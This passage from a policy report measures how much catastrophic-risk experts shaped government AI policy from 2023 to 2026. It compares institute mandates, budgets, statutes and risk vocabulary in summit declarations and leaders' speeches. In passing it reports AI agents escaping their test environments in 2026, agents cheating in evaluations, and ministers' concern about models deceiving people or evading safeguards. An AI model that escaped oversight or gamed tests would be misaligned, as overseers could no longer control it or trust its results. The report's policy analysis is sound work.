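Measured by preference attainment, the experts had gained almost nothing in British law by that date. They had gained support in Parliament, where the select committee recommended closing all ten gaps, but a select committee cannot change the law. Burnham made another announcement in early December, promising to push for major safeguards before the G20 summit he will host in Manchester in November 2027, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026).

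### The American centre after Executive Order 14110

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The institute was to carry out tasks that the order gave to the Commerce Department, but the order did not mention the institute. So when Donald Trump revoked the order, he removed many of the institute's tasks without abolishing it.

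Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) connects the revocation with a separate order of 23 January, in which Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's policy. Developers no longer had to report their safety tests, so the government lost a power to demand information. The AI Safety Institute kept its place within NIST, its spending instruction and its voluntary agreements with companies. Its own score therefore does not fall, although the experts had clearly lost a reporting requirement they valued.

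Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the centre's new name and tasks in June 2025. Slides from NIST (2025) describe the centre as still part of NIST and as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

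The 2025 renaming of the Safety Institute kept the testing that the experts had wanted but changed other parts of the remit. The centre would go on making voluntary agreements with developers, as the innovation-policy group SSTI reported, and would look for AI abilities that could help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI and the state of international competition, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Its list of tasks no longer included the Biden administration's plan for standards to authenticate AI-generated content, which addressed a present-day harm.

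In July 2025 the administration gave the centre more work in its AI Action Plan. *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, a page on the reference site Longterm Wiki, counts 17 tasks. The plan has no legal force of its own, so the added work did not strengthen the legal basis of the centre's mandate.

The centre's present name followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)). Counting the new name as a new mandate would overstate the change here, because the duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match those of June 2025 almost word for word, apart from "SI" in place of "AI".

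### Access without a right to access

Under Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, developers can let government officials examine their most capable unreleased models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. An abandoned draft from May had allowed 90 days. Some in industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

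Developers take part voluntarily. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and Tech Policy Press notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Commerce Department used separate powers for its export-control action against Anthropic that month. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that in September the vice president was still praising cooperation with AI companies over regulating them.

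The experts can claim partial success with the June order. They had asked for governments to see the most advanced models, and the order gives officials a 30-day window to do so. But they had also wanted auditors to have access even if the company refused, and the order gives officials no power to require it.

### The line to the White House

The May draft would have had officials consult the director of NIST directly, but BGR found that the signed June order sends them through the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. In about April, Lutnick had already invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help run the centre.

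Former officials have said the centre's staff were asked to report informally to the White House. By October the arrangement was becoming more formal. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarising an article in The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

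None of this required a new law, and the centre's published tasks stayed the same. A measure based on legal documents would therefore miss a large change in who directs the work. The three officials would be closer to decisions about frontier models, but critics would also have more reason to fear that the White House might mute the centre's findings.

### Two bills to write the centre into law

Members of Congress have proposed giving the centre a founding statute. The House science committee's bill, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call reported that Obernolte tried to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, then withdrew the amendment because the right number was unclear. He was also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a wider draft that would combine the centre's statute with rules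 on frontier model safety and override many state AI laws.

Experts could gain a permanent federal testing centre but lose state laws that place binding duties on developers. A scale that counts only the centre would record a gain in influence, even if developers ended up with fewer obligations.

A statute can found a centre without giving it much power. Under a separate bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), NIST's director or someone the director chooses would lead the centre, and its staff could report breaches of scientific integrity anonymously. These provisions would make it harder for the White House to take over the centre or quietly alter its findings. But the centre would have no new enforcement authority and could not require a company to share data.

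The bill also bars federal, state and local agencies from regulating companies with information those companies gave the centre. This might encourage companies to be frank, but if a developer told the centre about a dangerous model, the centre could not pass the information to an agency for regulatory use. Moving from a spending instruction to this statute would raise the centre's score from 3 to 4 but remove one way it could reach 5.

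Lieu's statute would also expire six years after enactment. If Congress passed it in 2027, it would outlast the change of president in January 2029 but would need renewal in 2033. Neither bill has become law. Unless the present Congress passes them before it ends in early January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The European Union and South Korea

The European Commission created its AI Office by a decision in January 2024. The AI Act, which took effect that August, gives the Commission powers over developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission exercises them through the office. The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply.

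These powers let the Commission demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. No other body in this comparison has similar powers. The British committee asked in November 2026 for powers that the EU had put into law in 2024.

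South Korea's institute had no statute when it opened in November 2024. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act the following month, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. The Act permits but does not require the science minister to run an institute for AI safety. The ministry, not the institute, has the power to investigate companies and fine them. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is a very small amount for a company that trains frontier models.

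### Scores for 2023, 2025 and 2026

| Body | End of 2023 | End of 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| US centre | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| South Korean institute | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Two of these scores depend on judgement. The American institute gets a 2 for 2023 because the Biden administration founded it to carry out an executive order, but a stricter scorer would give it a 1 because the order did not name it. The EU gets a 5 on the assumption that the powers due in August 2026 began on time, and this score reflects what the Commission is allowed to do rather than what it has done.

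No score fell between 2023 and 2025, even though the American government revoked its main AI order and both the British and American bodies lost the word "safety". Part of the explanation is that the scale measures legal form and ignores what a body is supposed to work on. Content needs a separate assessment:

| Body | Strength in late 2026 | How much of the mandate concerns catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
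| UK AISI | 1 | Most: weapons, cyber-attacks and alignment, alongside fraud and child abuse |
| US centre | 3 | Some: weapons and cyber testing, alongside competition and standards |
| EU AI Office | 5 | Some: duties on the most capable models, alongside copyright, transparency and innovation |
| South Korean institute | 4 | Some: safety research, under a law that also promotes the AI industry |

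The British institute has the weakest legal mandate, but also the one closest to the experts' concerns. Britain would rank last of the four governments on legal strength alone, but at or near the top on budget or technical staff.

The six American tasks listed on NIST's page show how to assess a mandate's content. One plainly concerns severe risks, because it covers testing for national security dangers. Two more, on security guidelines and on coordinating tests with other agencies, could support that work. The other three concern rival countries' systems, foreign influence and resistance to "burdensome" regulation abroad. The last of these could lead American officials to oppose the kind of law that the experts want other governments to pass.

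The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Read strictly, that wording would exclude loss of control, which many experts fear precisely because nobody could demonstrate it safely in advance. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents escaped their test environments, weaken that reading. NIST's page also links to the centre's research on agents that cheat in evaluations, so the centre's staff have evidently not kept to the three examples.

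### How durable statutes are

The record since 2023 only partly supports the common view that statute is the most durable sign of influence because a legislature has to vote to remove it.

Legislatures can postpone a statute before it takes effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The rules that matter most to catastrophic-risk experts, those for general-purpose models, stayed in place. The delay may therefore be better evidence of setbacks for other campaigners than for these experts.

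South Korea passed its AI law and then announced that it would impose no fines for at least the first year. A scorer who looked only at the text would give the ministry full credit for a penalty that companies did not yet face. Canada budgeted for an office to enforce its planned AI law, but the bill died in January 2025 when the government suspended Parliament.

A statute can also fail because nobody can enforce it. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, cited Britain's early factory laws. These were meant to protect child workers but achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. The history supports this conclusion, although it also suits a minister who has a well-staffed institute and no AI statute.

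Bodies without a statutory basis have lasted better than their legal position would suggest. UK AISI has survived two changes of prime minister, a change of governing party and the abolition of its department. The American centre has outlasted the executive order it was founded to carry out. However, two bodies over three years are not much evidence, and both governments also had uses for them beyond catastrophic risk.

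But governments could change what these bodies do far more easily than they could have changed a statute. Kyle redefined UK AISI's remit in a written statement, and Trump ended Executive Order 14110 with a signature. Delaying just part of the AI Act took the EU about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025, and required the consent of both the European Parliament and the member states. Statute therefore seems to protect the content of a mandate more than the existence of the body that carries it out.

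Statutes also take time to pass and come into force, so they are misleading about when the experts had influence. The EU's score reaches 5 in 2026 because of powers that legislators negotiated in 2023. The British government tabled its amendment within months of the summer's incidents, yet UK AISI's score has not changed. Recording when legislators agreed to each power, when it came into force and when officials first used it would separate old influence from new and show which laws had never been enforced.

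## Risk language in summit declarations, speeches and legislatures

Official language can change much faster than statutes, so it is one of the earliest signs of a change in experts' standing. Word counts are easy to produce, but they are also easy to misread because a speaker can use the same word to warn of a danger or to mock people who do.

### How word counting works

The first step in measuring risk language is to choose which words to count. The core list here has four entries: "catastrophe" or "catastrophic", "existential", "extinction", and "loss of control" or "lose control". Catastrophic-risk experts use these words for their main fears, and officials seldom need them for anything else in a text about AI. Three more common groups go on separate lists: "risk", "safe" and "safety", and "secure" and "security". These words occur often enough to give usable numbers, but people also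 use them about food, jobs and energy.

The list of words to count has to be fixed before anyone reads the texts. Someone who had already read the 2024 Seoul texts might add "severe", which ministers used there eight times, and this would move Seoul from zero to the top of the core ranking. Adding the word may be sensible, but whoever does the count should then search every text for it and publish the results with and without it.

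Long texts contain more of every word, so the next step is to divide by length:

uses per 1,000 words = uses ÷ words in the text × 1,000

For a declaration wholly about AI, researchers can divide the count of risk words by the length of the text. Most parliamentary speeches concern other subjects, so the denominator there should be the speeches that mention AI. Without it, the count will rise whenever politicians talk more about any aspect of AI.

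Finally, someone reads a sample of the uses in context, removes those with another meaning, and marks those where the speaker denies or dismisses the danger. In short texts such as summit declarations, they can check every use.

### The four summit declarations

The table covers the body of each text, without its title, headings or closing list of signatories, and combines the three Seoul documents. The figures in brackets are uses per 1,000 words. "Risk-based" counts as a use of "risk", but "safeguard" and "cybersecurity" don't count. Lengths will differ slightly if hyphens and names are treated differently.

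| Summit | Words | Core list | "Risk" | "Safe", "safety" | "Secure", "security" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 1,135 | 1 (0.9) | 18 (15.9) | 15 (13.2) | 1 (0.9) |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 2,884 | 0 | 27 (9.4) | 52 (18.0) | 15 (5.2) |
| Paris, February 2025 | 797 | 0 | 1 (1.3) | 6 (7.5) | 2 (2.5) |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 891 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (3.4) |

SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) put the first declaration at about 1,300 words, probably because that figure includes the signatories. Dividing by 1,300 instead would lower the rate for "risk" from 15.9 to 13.8.

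The core list is nearly useless on these texts. Its only hit is in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), where governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also mentioned "issues of control" twice, which a search for "loss of control" misses. On this measure, Bletchley differs from the other three summits by a single word, which a different drafter could easily have left out.

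The more common words show a clearer pattern, though not a steady decline. "Risk" became less frequent with each summit, while "safety" was more frequent in Seoul than at Bletchley. Fourteen of the 52 uses of "safety" in Seoul are in names, such as those of summits, institutes and reports. Governments with a safety institute use the word whenever they mention the institute, until they rename it. Word counts therefore partly reflect the institutional indicators, so a fall in both is weaker evidence than two independent falls would be.

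Three more uses of "safety" in the Seoul text concern employees, social safety nets and protection from disasters. The only use of "security" in the Bletchley text refers to food security. In the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the "I" in "AI" is often a lower-case "l", which looks the same on screen, so an exact search for "AI safety" finds only one of the seven uses in the leaders' declaration.

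Listing the dangers that governments named avoids some of these problems:

| Danger | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical threats | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cyber threats | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI escaping human control | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| False or manipulated information | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The count of risk words can fall even when governments describe the same dangers, as the Seoul ministerial statement shows. Ministers dropped "catastrophic", so the core score fell to zero. But they described the experts' two central fears in more detail than governments had at Bletchley: models that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could get round safeguards, deceive people or copy themselves without permission. They also planned to work out at what point such risks would become severe. An expert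 would probably have preferred the Seoul statement to the Bletchley text.

The Paris and New Delhi summit declarations dropped both the earlier risk terms and the dangers they described. The Paris text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), mentions "risks" only to the integrity of information, although participants did praise the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety. The closest passage in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) calls for a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" but doesn't explain what they are. The same text uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

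### The G7 statements

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, never used the core vocabulary in the four texts below.

| Text | Words on AI | "Risk" | "Safe", "safety" | "Secure", "security" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima AI Process statement, October 2023 | 361 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Apulia communiqué, June 2024 | About 900 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Kananaskis AI statement, June 2025 | About 1,020 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
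| Evian growth statement, June 2026 | 106 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Apulia figures cover the main block of paragraphs on AI but omit short later passages on courts and the military. The Kananaskis figures omit an annex on helping businesses adopt AI.

In 2023 and 2024, G7 leaders mentioned risks only in general terms, usually in the same sentence as benefits. The G7 (2023) recognised a need "to manage risks" but named none. In the 2024 communiqué, one of the five mentions of risk concerns labour markets. The G7 (2025) statement mentions only the risks of disruption and of exclusion from the technology, the second of which worried developing countries. Counting mentions of risk therefore does not distinguish fear of missing out on AI from fear of AI itself.

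Leaders remained interested in digital matters. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reports that these made up 47 per cent of all the commitments leaders made at Kananaskis, a share that had risen at every summit since 2009. Risk language was near its lowest level even though this share was at its peak.

Evian is harder to measure. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) contains the word "risk" nine times, but eight of those uses concern trade, growth, quantum technology and other economic matters. The ninth is in a paragraph on frontier AI, where leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss its risks and opportunities. One use in 106 words is a rate of 9.4 per 1,000, the same as Seoul's, but in so short a passage one more use would double the rate and one fewer would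 reduce it to zero.

The growth statement was also only part of what the leaders agreed. President Emmanuel Macron of France, the host, said they had adopted nine statements, according to a transcript from the G7 Research Group, and a fair count for 2026 would need to include them all. Bitter quotes a commitment to "impartial evaluations" of AI models that does not appear in the growth statement. Digital commitments were a smaller share of the total than in 2025, but Bitter considers them more substantial. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended a working session with the leaders for the first time, to discuss access to frontier models and threats to national security.

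### Two prime ministers

Speeches by people who held the same office are easier to compare, because one person is responsible for the wording of each. The two speeches below are almost the same length.

| | Sunak, October 2023 | Starmer, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 2,152 | 2,120 |
| Core list | 2 (0.9) | 0 |
| "Risk", all uses | 16 (7.4) | 5 (2.4) |
| "Risk" as a danger from AI | 15 (7.0) | 1 (0.5) |
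| "Safe", "safety" | 18 (8.4) | 6 (2.8) |

Sunak's rate for "risk" is three times Starmer's when every use is counted, and fifteen times Starmer's after a hand check removes uses that don't clearly refer to danger from AI. The check removes one of Sunak's uses, about the risk of political failure. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer (2025) clearly referred to danger from AI only when he mentioned experts who warn about "safety risks". He also spoke of a stroke patient's risk of paralysis, praised entrepreneurs for taking risks, said that fear of "a small risk" makes people miss a large opportunity, and called being left behind the "far bigger risk".

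Even that mention understates what Starmer said about policy. He went on to say that the previous government had been right to found the AI Safety Institute and that his own would build on it. He objected to governments concentrating on safety and leaving everything else to the market. RUSI's *Shifting the UK's AI Focus* called his plan a shift towards economic growth as the guiding principle of AI policy, which fits the speech. The word count is not evidence that he wanted to abandon testing.

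Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that in the most extreme cases humanity could "lose control of AI completely", and quoted the experts' statement on extinction. He then told people not to lose sleep over it and said that some experts thought it would never happen. But he concluded that leaders had to take the warnings seriously however unlikely the danger was, so the passage is closer to a warning than a dismissal. A simple count of the word "risk" would include his reassurance, "This is not a risk", as another use of the word.

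The occasions also differed. Sunak was about to host a safety summit, and Starmer was launching a plan for economic growth. Comparing two prime ministers controls for office, but a fairer test would also match the occasion, for example by comparing their speeches at safety summits or at launches of industrial plans.

### When the words count against the cause

The American pair shows why raw counts can mislead. LBC's *Vice president Harris sets out measures* (2023) reports that on the first day of the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then vice-president, said safety had to go beyond "existential" fears and cover bias, discrimination and disinformation. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she asked whether it was not existential for a person to lose their health plan because of a faulty algorithm. She used the experts' word to argue for attention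 to other harms. Researchers who study present-day harms could claim the passage as a success, but in a count of core words it would register as influence by the catastrophic-risk experts.

J. D. Vance's speech in Paris shows how a count of risk and safety terms can rise when a speaker mocks concern about safety. He began by saying that he was not there to talk about AI safety, according to the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) notes that he did add that not all concerns about safety should "go out the window". VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI* reports his complaint that overregulation stops innovators from taking necessary "risks".

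Those four remarks use "safety" three times and "risk" once, and none names a danger from AI. Someone counting these words could score each use as 1 if the speaker takes the danger seriously, 0 if the use is neutral and −1 if the speaker dismisses it. Vance's remarks, with two dismissals, one concession and one neutral use, would then score −1 instead of 4. Scoring requires judgement, so two people should code the same speech separately and report how often they agree.

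### The autumn of 2026

Nobody appears to have published a count of risk words in leaders' speeches from the autumn of 2026. Such a count would now be harder to do for American texts, because Trump's order of 29 September replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. In 2023 Sunak had used "super intelligence" for the most extreme kind of AI, which humanity might fail to control, but an American agency may now use it for any AI system.

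A list of risk terms that includes "superintelligence" would therefore show a sharp rise in concern in Washington after that date. Mentions of "AI" would fall at the same time, so a rate calculated per mention of "AI" would rise even more. NIST's testing centre kept nearly the same duties, so actual concern may have barely changed. The best remedy is to treat "SI" and "AI" as the same word in American texts and drop "superintelligence" from the risk list.

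British statements that autumn pose a different difficulty, which is that similar language can accompany different policies. Narayan's warning of 12 October against relying solely on companies to assess their own systems was much the same as Sunak's objection, three years earlier, to companies "marking their own homework". But Sunak concluded that Britain should test models and not rush to regulate, whereas Narayan's government tabled legal powers a week after he spoke.

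The Cabinet Office also named loss of control that day as something a bill might deal with. This is better evidence than most uses of the core vocabulary, because officials used the phrase about a possible law. The lists would miss Burnham's promise in December to push for major safeguards, since "safeguards" isn't on any of them.

### Legislatures

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, publishes the best-known count of AI mentions in legislatures, based on the official proceedings of several dozen countries. The 2024 edition found 1,247 mentions in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. The 2025 edition, which covered 75 countries, found 1,557 in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024.

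The two editions give different totals for 2023, probably because they covered different countries or records. Mentions appear to fall by 13 per cent from 2023 to 2024 if the 2023 figure comes from the older edition and the 2024 figure from the newer one, but they rose by 21 per cent within the newer edition. Figures in this kind of series are safe to compare only within one edition.

The index also does not separate talk of severe risks from other talk of AI, so a member who wants AI to shorten hospital waiting lists adds as much to the total as one who fears extinction. The figures can supply the denominator, the total volume of AI talk, but not the share that concerns severe risks. No published study seems to isolate catastrophic risk in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, or in the Congressional Record, the record of the US Congress, and follow it from 2023 to 2026.

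Such a study would be fairly simple, since both records are public and searchable. The researcher would collect every speech that mentions AI, find those with a core word, read them and work out

share = speeches that take catastrophic AI risk seriously ÷ all speeches that mention AI

Suppose members made 1,000 speeches mentioning AI in one year, 50 of which took catastrophic risk seriously, and two years later made 3,000, of which 90 did. The number of speeches taking catastrophic risk seriously would have risen by 80 per cent, which means the subject takes up more of the legislature's time. Their share of all AI speeches would have fallen from 5 per cent to 3, because speeches on other AI subjects grew faster.

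The study should also report how many different members made the speeches. Ninety speeches by five campaigners would suggest that the experts had a few committed allies, whereas ninety by sixty members would suggest that their concern had spread.

### "Security" in place of "safety"

Officials have also been replacing the word "safe". "Safe, secure and trustworthy" was the standard description of good AI in international texts of 2023 and 2024, and it still appeared in the Paris declaration. In June 2025 the G7 leaders wrote "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" instead, and used the older phrase only in the title of a plan they had made the year before. In New Delhi the phrase became "secure, trustworthy and robust".

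A change of label from "safety" to "security" explains only part of the fall in "safety" in the G7 texts. If officials were only swapping labels, "safe", "safety", "secure" and "security" together would stay about as frequent as before. Their combined rate was about 8 uses per 1,000 words in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 8 in 2025, but three of the eight uses in 2025 concern jobs and energy. Without those three, the 2025 rate is about 5.

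Replacement of "safety" with "security" explains much less at the summits. The combined rate of the two words was 14.1 at Bletchley, 23.2 in Seoul, 10.0 in Paris and 3.4 in New Delhi. Even if every "security" in New Delhi replaced an earlier "safety", the combined rate was still about three-quarters lower than at Bletchley.

"Security" also varies too much in meaning to be a simple replacement for "safety". In New Delhi, governments wrote of "security in AI systems", which usually means protecting the systems from attackers. When Kyle explained the new name of Britain's institute in 2025, he mostly meant protecting people from criminals and weapons makers who use AI. The G7's "national security" can cover both, as well as staying ahead of rival countries. Even specialists did not always keep "safety" and "security" distinct. RUSI used "AI security" and "AI safety" for the same British policy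 a month before the institute changed its name.

Loss of control, the experts' main concern, is the danger most likely to be dropped when official language shifts to "security", because it can happen without an attacker. It is therefore useful to check whether a text that makes this shift still mentions loss of control. Kyle's statement does, since it cites Bengio's warning about danger from the models themselves, but the New Delhi declaration and the Kananaskis statement do not.

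### Experts, public alarm or the host

The host's agenda best explains the risk language in the summit texts. On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders issued a statement on a process that Japan had started. It used "risk" 5.5 times per 1,000 words and contained none of the core vocabulary. Two days later all seven governments signed the British text, which used "risk" 15.9 times per 1,000 words and included "catastrophic". The governments are very unlikely to have changed their views on AI in two days. The G7 statement was mainly about a code of conduct, but the host chose that subject too.

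Eighteen of the countries represented at Bletchley, including France, Germany, India, Japan and Australia, also backed the Seoul ministerial statement and the Paris and New Delhi declarations, as did the European Union. In 27 months they went from warning of catastrophic harm to signing the New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "risk". Yet Australia and Germany each opened an institute with "safety" in its name in 2026, so their signatures in New Delhi are a poor guide to what they thought about risk.

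Each host had its own reasons. Britain wanted to lead on safety. Before the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean hosts added innovation and fair access to the agenda, according to the UK Government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. India was the first host from the Global South, according to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and its summit ended with about $200 billion in investment pledges. The Indian summit's declaration is largely about access to AI, skills and economic development.

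The language probably became blander partly because more governments had to agree on it. Bletchley had 29 signatories, Paris 60 and New Delhi 89, including Russia, Iran and the United States. But in Seoul the larger group produced the stronger text. There, 28 ministers and representatives signed a statement with 12.4 uses of "risk" per 1,000 words and a detailed account of both weapons and loss of control, while eleven leaders signed a declaration with 5.9 uses per 1,000 words and no mention of weapons. Britain and the United States did not sign the Paris declaration, so its wording is not evidence of their views.

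Specific phrases are clearer evidence of experts' influence than counts of risk-related words. Sunak quoted the experts' extinction statement word for word. The ministers in Seoul referred to "autonomous replication and adaptation", a technical term that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had used in a 2023 study. Ministers are unlikely to have come up with that phrase themselves. A rare expression with a known origin is better evidence of influence than frequent use of a common word like "safety", although it shows only that somebody who knew the experts' vocabulary helped with the draft.

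Public alarm is harder to separate from the other explanations. Sunak presented his speech as an answer to people's fears, and Starmer acknowledged that rapid change could be worrying "when experts warn about safety risks", which makes the experts a source of the alarm. Events also affect the language leaders use. "Frontier" AI was missing from the Paris, Kananaskis and New Delhi texts and returned at Evian in June 2026, where leaders gave the rapid advance of frontier models as their reason for acting. Five days before that statement, the American government had made Anthropic withdraw two models, and Bitter reports that this made dependence on American technology a leading topic of the discussions. Some of the leaders may have worried more about losing access to the models than about what the models could do.

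## Whether the figures show a peak in 2023 and a decline in 2025

The common account is that governments listened to catastrophic-risk experts in 2023 and stopped listening in 2025. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) makes the fullest case for the decline. Besides the Paris summit and the renamed institutes, Kraus cites NATO's plan to accept more risk in order to adopt new technology faster and the European Commission's withdrawal of a proposed law on AI liability. At the Munich Security Conference, a pledge by AI companies to limit risks to elections expired without a replacement. Nearly all of this evidence concerns what governments said or planned to legislate. British funding is hard to describe as a retreat, since by August 2025, when Kraus wrote, Britain had announced £66 million and then £240 million for UK AISI.

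### The indicators side by side

Each cell in the table below compares a year with the one before. In 2022 none of the institutes existed and no AI summit had been held, so "up" in 2023 often means only that something began. The table lists British and Canadian money under the year when the financial year starts, and American money under the year when the president or Congress acted.

| Place | Indicator | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
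|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Institute's annual budget | Up | Flat | Up | Up |
| Britain | Technical staff | Up | Up | Unknown | Up |
| Britain | Strength of mandate | Up | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Britain | Risk language of prime ministers | Up | Unknown | Down | Unknown |
| United States | President's budget request | Unknown | Up | Down | Up |
| United States | Appropriation | Flat | Up | Flat | Flat |
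| United States | Centre's staff | Unknown | Up | Down | Unknown |
| United States | Strength of mandate | Up | Up | Flat | Flat |
| United States | Risk language of vice-presidents | Up | Unknown | Down | Unknown |
| Canada | Institute's budget | Flat | Up | Flat | Up |
| European Union | Strength of mandate | Flat | Up | Flat | Up |
| South Korea | Strength of mandate | Flat | Up | Flat | Up |
| All countries | New institutes opened | Up | Up | Down | Down |
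| AI summits | Rate of "risk" in declarations | Up | Down | Down | Down |
| G7 | Rate of "risk" in leaders' texts | Up | Flat | Down | Unknown |

Several cells are open to dispute. Britain's budget rises in 2026 only because of the £120 million promised in October; the earlier plan was to cut it. The fall in American staff in 2025 is based on reports of expected dismissals. British technical staff more than tripled between May 2024 and mid-2026, but there is no figure for 2025, the year of the supposed decline, so the growth in that year is unknown.

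Only official language clearly peaks in 2023. Nine of the fifteen series rose that year, but nine also rose in 2024, when governments provided most of the funding and legislation. The first American appropriation, Canada's first budget and the EU's AI Act all date from 2024, and half of the twelve institutes opened that year.

Seven series fell in 2025. Four of them measure language, and the other three are the American president's budget request, the American centre's staff and the number of new institutes. No series in the table rises every year. Each available figure for British technical staff is higher than the one before, and the running total of institutes also kept growing, though a running total cannot fall. No mandate lost strength, but the scale does not cover the duty to report safety tests, which Trump ended.

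The common account, that influence peaked in 2023 and declined in 2025, is therefore right about official language and the first year of Trump's second term, but wrong about money and law almost everywhere else.

Some of the decline also started before 2025. Kraus notes that France, which had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose binding rules for them. By then France had a leading AI company, Mistral, and a former minister who had co-founded the company lobbied for lighter rules. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that Congressman Jay Obernolte said in April 2024 that his colleagues had become "much more realistic" and no longer pictured an army of evil robots. Two years later he argued that CAISI needed close to $100 million a year.

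### Three readings of 2025

Perhaps the experts lost their influence in 2025 but budgets took longer to reflect it. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after the Paris summit, explains how this could have happened. In 2023 politicians knew that they understood little about AI, so experts who explained the technology could add their own policy advice. By 2025 politicians thought they understood it, and their aides could easily find out which side an expert had taken in earlier fights over regulation. No party had adopted the experts' cause, and voters told pollsters that they supported safety rules but ranked other issues far higher.

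If Leicht's argument also applied to money, budgets should have held steady for about a year and then fallen as governments took new decisions. Governments took three such decisions after the Paris summit and before the alarming models of spring 2026. In June 2025 Britain planned a 9 per cent cut for its institute, in January 2026 Congress kept CAISI's $10 million, and the Trump administration then asked for more than twice as much. Only the British decision fits, and only weakly. Trump's proposed cut to NIST in 2025 doesn't fit either, because it came within months of his taking office, with no lag. Leicht's argument works better for legislation, which needs the party support he found missing. In Britain, for example, Labour's promised AI bill never appeared.

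The experts' agenda may instead have survived under the name of national security. Thian notes in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* that the renamed UK AISI's new partners included the interior ministry, the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Goldman (2026) writes in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the Trump administration was returning to Biden-era policies, but justified them more by immediate threats to national security than by ethics or existential danger.

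Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* had given a reason to expect this. An institute that tests models can warn of foreign threats and spot useful technology early, so it appeals to ministers with no interest in AI safety.

If this reading is right, budgets and staff should hold steady, tests for weapons and hacking should continue, and intelligence officials should gain posts. "Security" should replace "safety", and ethics and loss of control should get less attention. Much of this happened. A GCHQ official ran the British institute for ten months, and Reuters reported that in October 2026 Trump made Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, his AI czar. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that in March 2025 NIST told the scientists it worked with to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and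 "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them.

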